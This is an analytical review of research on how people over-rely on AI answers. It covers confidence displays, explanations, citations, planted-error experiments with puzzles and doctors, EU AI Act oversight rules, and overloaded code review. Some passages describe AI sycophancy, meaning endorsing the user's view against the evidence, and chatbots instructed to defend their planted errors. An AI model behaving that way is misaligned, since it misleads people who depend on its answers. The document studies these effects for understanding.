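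Word shading was meant to make people careful, but it raised their agreement with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%, almost as much as it raised their agreement with correct ones, from 82.7% to 88.6%. The scores for reasoning steps did not change agreement, but they reduced checking. People opened a link for 31.8% of answers, down from 55.7%, and also searched the web less. None of the three displays made people reliably more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores themselves were part of the problem, because models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

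### Explanations

An explanation should be more useful than a tone of voice, because a reader can check it for mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the answer was correct | Agreed when the answer was wrong |
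|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong, because the researchers took the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those to which fewer than half of a pilot group knew the answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, though more for correct ones, and people still accepted more than four in five of the wrong answers. With an explanation, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% for correct answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong ones.

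Some explanations contained evidence of their own error. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is only about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the explanations for correct answers did, so a contradiction was a very good sign of error in this set. Most people still agreed with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). The contradictions arose naturally on particular questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

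*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. High-school graduates were paid a bonus for judging correctly whether the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, and half the solutions were wrong. Each group of 25 saw the solutions alone or with one of four additions: an argument that the solution was correct, arguments for and against it, the reasoning trace (the text the model produced while working out its answer), or a summary of that trace.

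| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of correct answers much more. Reasoning traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers, and people who saw them judged as accurately overall as people who saw two-sided arguments (60.4%). Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so gaps of a few points may be due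 to chance. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with two-sided arguments, so they are worth testing on a larger scale.

Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards to defend the answer. An explanation that people find helpful may therefore have no connection with how the AI reached its answer.

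Experts might get more out of explanations because they can compare them with what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with brief reasons, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given a plain diagnosis.

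When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both correct, radiologists followed its advice about 90% of the time, whether it gave a list of possible diagnoses, step-by-step reasoning or a plain diagnosis. When both were wrong, 80.0% of those given the list still followed its top suggestion, compared with 30.4% of those given step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those given a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors. It clearly did better than the list, but no better than a plain diagnosis.

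Other results also count against their inference. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time even when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors, so they may not have been judging the advice by its reasoning. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% in the plain format. The benefit of the step-by-step format remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, though this left fewer cases in which the advice could make a difference. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, which is very little evidence about how doctors handle its errors.

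The harm from the list is easier to believe. The researchers plausibly suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so a doctor may stop considering others. The list may also have worked so differently from the two-sided explanations in the exam study because it gave the radiologists alternatives but no argument against the model's first choice.

Explanations can also reduce checking without changing what people accept. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, and could click to open two documents of evidence. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% of correct verdicts and 39.5% of wrong ones. Those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score used 72.8% and 35.5%, but the difference was not reliable. People opened all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation, and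 only 55 to 57% of the time with one. Even with an explanation, most people opened at least some of the evidence.

### Cited sources

Sources were the only addition in the Theta experiment that raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Without an explanation, the rise was about six percentage points and the fall was ten. When there was an explanation, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by less.

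The benefit came largely from what the links contained. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one could see that it contradicted the answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not and 19.5% when the answer came without links. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the links.

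A reader who doesn't open the links knows only that they exist, which is much weaker evidence. Several participants in the same experiment wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant, though their trust usually fell once they checked. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they give the answer little support.

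Precise numbers, like citations, can make an answer look trustworthy. Some participants in *Show me the evidence* treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although the documents did not identify their sources. The officer's letter had both a citation and a precise figure, but neither showed that the figure was for the right area.

### Agreement with the user

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a part of post-training, raters compare several replies to the same prompt, and the developer makes replies like the preferred one more likely. This rewards accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it. If raters find accuracy as hard to recognise as the readers studied by Steyvers and colleagues did, their choices will also reward whatever else makes a reply appealing.

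People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be why models produce overly convincing ones. They also hypothesize that, whatever raters prefer, a model that has written an answer is most likely to continue with text that supports it, so the explanation will sound confident even if the answer was close to a guess. Their experiments do not test either idea, and both could be true.

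Raters also tend to favour replies that agree with them. According to *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, this produces sycophancy, a tendency to endorse the user's view even when the evidence is against it. This incentive is real, but the review overstates it by describing user approval, not truth, as the model's main target. Developers also train models to be accurate, and the review has no measurements of how often current chatbots are sycophantic.

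Sycophancy makes leading questions risky. People often ask about something they already half believe and word the question to match. The model's reply depends heavily on that wording, but the user may take the reply for an independent opinion. The review calls the result "artificial confidence", a sense of certainty that comes from the form of the exchange rather than evidence.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the officer thinks it 60% likely that the family is over the limit and asks, "They're over the limit, aren't they?" The chatbot answers yes to 90% of such questions when the family is over the limit and to 80% when it is not. By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise the officer's estimate only to about 63%. But if the officer thinks the chatbot answers yes only 10% of the time when the family is not over the limit, the estimate will rise to 93%.

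A warning may not be enough to prevent this. The review cites formal models in which even ideally rational users drift into false confidence when a chatbot is only mildly sycophantic, even after being told about the risk. The officer would need to know roughly how often the chatbot agrees when it shouldn't, and a general warning does not include that figure. The officer could avoid suggesting an answer by asking what the limit is for a family of four in that area, but the chatbot might still give the limit for somewhere else.

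## What people do when the answer is wrong

To study what people do with wrong answers, researchers usually set up an AI assistant to make known mistakes, then count how often participants go along with them. This count can overstate the harm, because some participants would have made the same mistakes without the assistant. In several of the experiments below, researchers also measured how people did alone, and found less harm than they would have inferred from the count.

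### Puzzles with a secretly faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave base their case for cognitive surrender on three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles that invite a wrong first answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

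Participants with access to the assistant could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. The model had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation in both cases. Using the chat was optional, and all participants typed in their own final answers.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those who had it opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

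The table shows how many puzzles people got right in this experiment and in the third, which tested payment and feedback. The assistant columns include puzzles where participants didn't open the chat.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant correct | Assistant wrong | Points lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 14.3 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 |
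| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 |

The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

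### Why the 80% figure overstates the effect

In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said that people adopted the assistant's wrong answers over 80% of the time, but the rate was 79.8% in the first experiment and 73.2% across all three. The experiments do not show that wrong advice misleads about four people in five.

The figure for how often people followed wrong answers covers only those who chose to ask. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to ask, so the askers were not a typical group.

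The other reason is that the assistant gave the wrong answer that each puzzle already tempts people to give. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the assistant would probably have given the same answer without it.

Because chance decided who had the assistant and when it was wrong, the effect of the advice itself can be estimated from the accuracy figures. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it made no difference on puzzles where the chat stayed closed, the whole loss must have come from the 52.8% where participants opened it:

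effect where people asked = (45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

In 100 cases where someone asked and got a wrong answer, about 80 people followed it, but the advice added only about 27 of the resulting errors. By the same method, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points where people asked for it.

A housing authority deciding whether to give its officers a chatbot should consider the 27, which measures the errors the chatbot would add. An authority that relies on its officers to catch the chatbot's errors should consider the 80, because a wrong refusal that gets past an officer harms the family just as much if the officer would have made the same mistake alone.

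### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people did the puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. Everyone also did one puzzle without the assistant, as a baseline. The time limit cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Time pressure did not make people use the assistant more. They opened it on 49.9% of puzzles with a time limit and 53.9% without one, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). But people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer seldom found the right one. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, they rejected the wrong answer and gave the correct one in only 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong, which may include cases where they ran out of time.

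Shaw and Nave say that correct advice reduced the effect of the time limit. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy with correct advice fell by 8.7 points under time pressure, compared with 17.5 points among those who opened it once or never. But participants chose how often to open the chat. In the pooled analysis of all participants, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the assistant and with a correct one. Correct advice raised people's scores, but there is little evidence that it made them less sensitive to time pressure.

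In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

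The results in the table above are less encouraging. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 14.8 points when the assistant was wrong, but by 21.8 points when people had no assistant. Relative to working alone, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 18.7 points with payment and feedback, and by 11.7 points without them. The baseline rests on one puzzle per person, so this increase may be due to chance, but there was no clear decrease. People who try harder get more right on their own, so following bad advice can lower their accuracy by more.

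The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, because participants got either both or neither. Feedback may explain much of the combined effect, since it showed participants that the assistant was often wrong. The housing officer rarely gets such feedback, because a family that is wrongly refused may not know that the decision was wrong.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers in each of the first two experiments. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them in the first experiment, but not reliably so in the second.

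### Giving up on "I don't know"

The puzzles didn't let people say they didn't know, which most jobs allow. An officer who is unsure of a limit, for example, can put the file aside and ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI answer is available.

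The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the repeat, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 3% of the time.

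Wrong answers carried no penalty in these two experiments, so people had little reason to decline to answer. In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the experiment in which they saw a reminder of this rule at every question. The last column shows what is left after subtracting correct answers and refusals to answer.

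| Group | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

The AI's errors replaced correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. The share of correct answers fell, so some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. These figures cover everyone in each group, including people who never asked the AI, so they avoid the main problems with the 80% figure.

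Money made people more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and declined to answer more often. Even so, under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average participant without it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now put an AI summary above their results. With no money at stake, people who saw it declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who did not see it, and gave 7% correct answers, compared with 27%. The effect therefore occurs even when people don't choose to ask the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and no money at stake rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on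 average, compared with 29.6 for those without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know it was usually wrong. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe its answer about a turtle. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Whether it is reasonable to act on such a tool's answers depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm its errors do, and how much effort it takes to check them.

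The results show how people behave when an AI fails without warning on questions they cannot judge for themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

### What overreliance looks like on screen

Final answers do not show how people arrived at them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people, most of them young, as they worked on three tasks with a chatbot that made planted errors. Participants needed something different in each task to spot an error.

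| Task | Planted errors | What would expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | Common sense |
| Summarise a 700-word science article | 11 altered facts | The article itself |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | A web search |

The researchers told the chatbot to defend its errors if questioned. For example, it argued that matches are vital on the moon because oxygen is limited, though a match will not burn there.

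They then used software to sort short stretches of activity into groups and looked for groups linked to keeping many or few of the errors. In the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept few copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the summary and trip-planning tasks, a period of steady reading at the start never appeared in the groups linked to keeping many errors.

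In the ranking task, the more reliant participants went back to the chatbot's list for one item after another, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read the chatbot's answer once and then ranked the items themselves. One of them had asked only about conditions on the moon and possible uses for each item, not for a ranking. This is cognitive offloading in the sense used earlier, as when the officer asks where to find the table of limits.

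Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat, and then accepted the wrong ranking. Liu and colleagues interpret this as initial doubt that gave way to trust. These people may well have been suspicious, but asking the chatbot again does not check its answer against anything outside the chatbot. Models outside the laboratory do not always repeat a wrong answer when a user objects, and some withdraw correct ones, so an officer who asks "Are you sure?" learns little from whether the answer changes.

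The findings are correlations, and the researchers probably encouraged reliance by telling participants to use the chatbot and setting time limits meant to make its help necessary. They also assigned each stretch of activity the participant's score for the whole task, so the analysis cannot link a particular paste to a particular error. Someone who checked a paragraph carefully before pasting it would also look reliant in the log. Frequent pasting might be a reason for software to prompt users to check the text, but it does not prove that they failed to check it.

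### Whether people learn from errors they see

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more careful after watching a tool fail. They were interested in the uneven abilities of AI systems, which can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard.

In one study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

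Average bids for a chance to use the tool were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, that chance was worth about 45 cents on average after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids moved in the right direction, but fell by only six cents when the value fell by about 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams and may have doubted their ability to do so, and because some people dislike gambling even at good odds.

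Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, since easy failures suggest that the tool is unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance, though participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell slightly more after easy failures. People may not treat a mistake on a simple task as a reason to expect others, which fits the earlier concern that they carry trust from one task to another.

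Unlike the participants in this experiment, who all learned whether each diagram was right or wrong, users who act blindly usually do not find out whether an output was correct. If the officer never opens the table of limits, he or she will see a letter with the wrong limit as another success for the chatbot, and may trust it more when he or she should trust it less.

### Doctors with flawed advice

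Professionals have more knowledge to check an answer against, and some careful trials have tested doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

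Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of doctors in each group consulted the AI.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about twice as much, or roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the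 first-choice diagnosis.

The trial had no group without AI, so the second group may have done worse partly because it missed out on help, and the flawed advice may not have made doctors worse than they would have been alone. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have done some good. Still, 20 hours of training, free choice about whether to consult the AI and access to other resources were not enough to protect these doctors from the AI's errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial that tested a remedy with 72 doctors.

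People early in their training seem to have trouble telling whether an AI's influence is good or bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They had evidently noticed the influence, but the students it harmed gave no sign of knowing that it had harmed them. Because more students improved than got worse, telling them all to ignore the AI would have left most of those affected worse off.

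### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives the clearest estimate of how many doctors would have made the AI's mistake without seeing its suggestions. In the study, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by language models. An AI assistant listened and made diagnostic suggestions. The doctor could see them on screen in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the software recorded the suggestions but hid them.

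Each doctor could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without. The researchers chose difficult cases and the doctors could not use any other aids, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

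When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). As a baseline, when the suggestion was wrong but hidden from the doctor, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). So in most of the cases where a doctor agreed with a wrong suggestion, the doctor might well have made the same error without seeing it.

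The adjusted difference was 17 points, but with so few consultations the true effect could range from a reduction of about 3 points to an increase of about 37. The result is consistent with the assistant misleading nobody, and also with an effect larger than the one in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a reader would have seen only that doctors agreed with the assistant's errors more than half the time.

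Doctors and language models may make the same mistakes because both find the same cases misleading. This limits how much a human reviewer can add, even one who never looks at the model's answer before deciding. A doctor who independently reaches the same wrong diagnosis will take the agreement as confirmation.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, while on the easiest quarter doctors did 7.7 points worse with it than without it. The assistant may sometimes have led doctors to abandon obvious diagnoses. The pattern could also come from the way the researchers ranked the cases, which was by how well doctors had done on them without help. A case on which those doctors were lucky would count as easy, and the assistant would then look harmful on it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for later work.

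Consultations lasted about 11% longer when the assistant's suggestions were visible, but doctors still rated it 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness.

### A trial that found no copying

The largest trial with real patients gives a more reassuring result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients or their carers. Patients assigned to PreA told it about their symptoms. It then wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read just before the consultation.

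Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. One might expect doctors with so little time to adopt whatever the report contained.

Tao and colleagues compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without PreA. A computer program did little better than chance at telling the two kinds of notes apart. The researchers also found no significant differences in the notes on medical history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

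The specialists read the reports on the patient's phone, which the researchers chose to prevent copying into the notes. No group in the trial could paste the text directly, so the trial does not show what doctors would do if the report appeared in their own software, where many commercial products would put it.

Doctors can also rely on a report without copying it. A doctor can adopt a suggested diagnosis but word it differently, and if the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, the notes will look no different. The specialists did pay attention to the suggestions, since 63 of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

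Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial could not measure what doctors do with wrong ones. When experts compared the reports with the doctors' notes, they found disagreement in only 2.8 to 5.7% of cases, although the relevant note was missing in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Doctors would have agreed with most of these reports whether they checked them carefully or accepted them without thinking. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can shorten consultations without visibly changing what doctors write, but it does not show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

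### How often anyone checks

None of these experiments directly measured how often people checked a wrong answer against something outside the chatbot. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found the same gap in the wider literature. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance (letting an answer affect a decision), but few directly measured scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) or verification (checking it against another source). They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, which is close to the difference between the checking rate *v* and the detection rate *d*.

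The gap matters because different behaviour can produce the same reliance. Suppose people reject 20% of a chatbot's wrong answers, roughly the share in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Everyone might check and only one person in five recognise the error (*v* = 1, *d* = 0.2), or only one in five might check and all of them recognise it (*v* = 0.2, *d* = 1). A manager should make errors easier to see in the first case and get more people to check in the second, but can't use the rejection rate alone to tell which case applies.

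The experiments with source links and evidence documents described earlier did record checking, but their participants knew they were in a study and had little else to do. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a busy officer would check.

People's accounts of what they did are a poor substitute for a record of it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who used a language model to search for a car reported a more satisfying experience, even when their decisions were less accurate. The medical students could not tell whether the AI had helped or harmed them. Surveys that ask workers how often they verify AI outputs depend on the same self-knowledge, and workers who are supposed to check have a reason to say that they do. Their answers may therefore reflect what they think they should do more than what they actually do.

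Blanchard and colleagues suggest looking at traces of behaviour instead, such as whether people consult a source or revise an answer. A housing authority could do this with records it may already have, by counting how often officers opened the table of income limits between receiving a draft refusal and sending it.

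## Why a required reviewer often fails to catch errors

In most of the experiments described so far, people could choose whether to check the AI's answer. Many laws and company policies remove that choice by requiring a person to review an AI system's output before it takes effect. But such a rule can't ensure that the reviewer reads closely or recognises an error.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

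The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of possible automation bias
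- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The list includes many of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't address whether overseers want to do the job well. Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

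*Annex III* of the Act lists high-risk areas of use, including education, employment and law enforcement. It also lists judging who is eligible for essential public assistance, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*. If the housing officer worked in the EU and used a system built for that purpose, Article 14 would probably cover it. A general chatbot that the officer opened on their own initiative would be harder to classify, because classification depends on a system's intended use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a similar point in *Regulating AI Agents* about AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk.

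These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, cites medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of such products. Machinery will have its own rules.

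Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They point out that the Act's duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, while the employer that uses the system controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat giving notice as enough to meet the duty. A notice would probably do little, since in Skitka's flight simulator a lesson on errors helped, but just being told to verify did not.

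It is unclear how a regulator would tell whether overseers were sufficiently aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Often nobody knows the right answer in a given case, which makes it hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the model.

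### Whether a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

A stronger objection is that these rules can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff be able to override it, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that research gives little reason to expect any of these to work. Police in London, for example, judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from the advice of risk assessment tools, but typically made worse decisions by detaining people the tool recommended releasing. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, however, managed to override many of their screening tool's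 errors.

Green concludes from this that a required reviewer can legitimise a system that should not be in use. COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about its errors and bias, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. If the court thought the program unsafe without a judge, its ruling depended on judges being able to correct the scores, and there was little evidence that they could. Requiring a reviewer also shifts blame from the senior officials who choose the system and the working conditions to the front-line employee who approved the decision.

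Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose a housing authority will accept at most one wrongful refusal per 100 letters, and the chatbot it is considering drafts three. If the authority assumes that officers will stop 90% of these errors, it expects 0.3 wrongful refusals per 100 letters and buys the chatbot. If officers actually stop 27%, as in the earlier example, about 2.2 get through. That is fewer than there would be without the officers, but the authority would have rejected the chatbot had it known how many errors they would miss.

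Some researchers respond that a poor check can be improved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accepts that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control, and calls for clear roles and responsibilities and for ways to measure how well oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and regulators should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make automation bias less likely, and that technical standards should refer to current research on that bias.

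Green would also keep human oversight, but an agency would first have to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using the system. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing, because a law that requires a reviewer but no such evidence lets the system run while its users find out whether the reviewer is effective. Article 14 does require *effective* oversight, so a reviewer's presence is not enough. But without an agreed test of effectiveness, a provider could meet that requirement on paper by using the kind of reviewer Green describes.

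### More work than reviewers can read

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product. The system logs each step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such logs to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the pool of reviewers had grown by only half.

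| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

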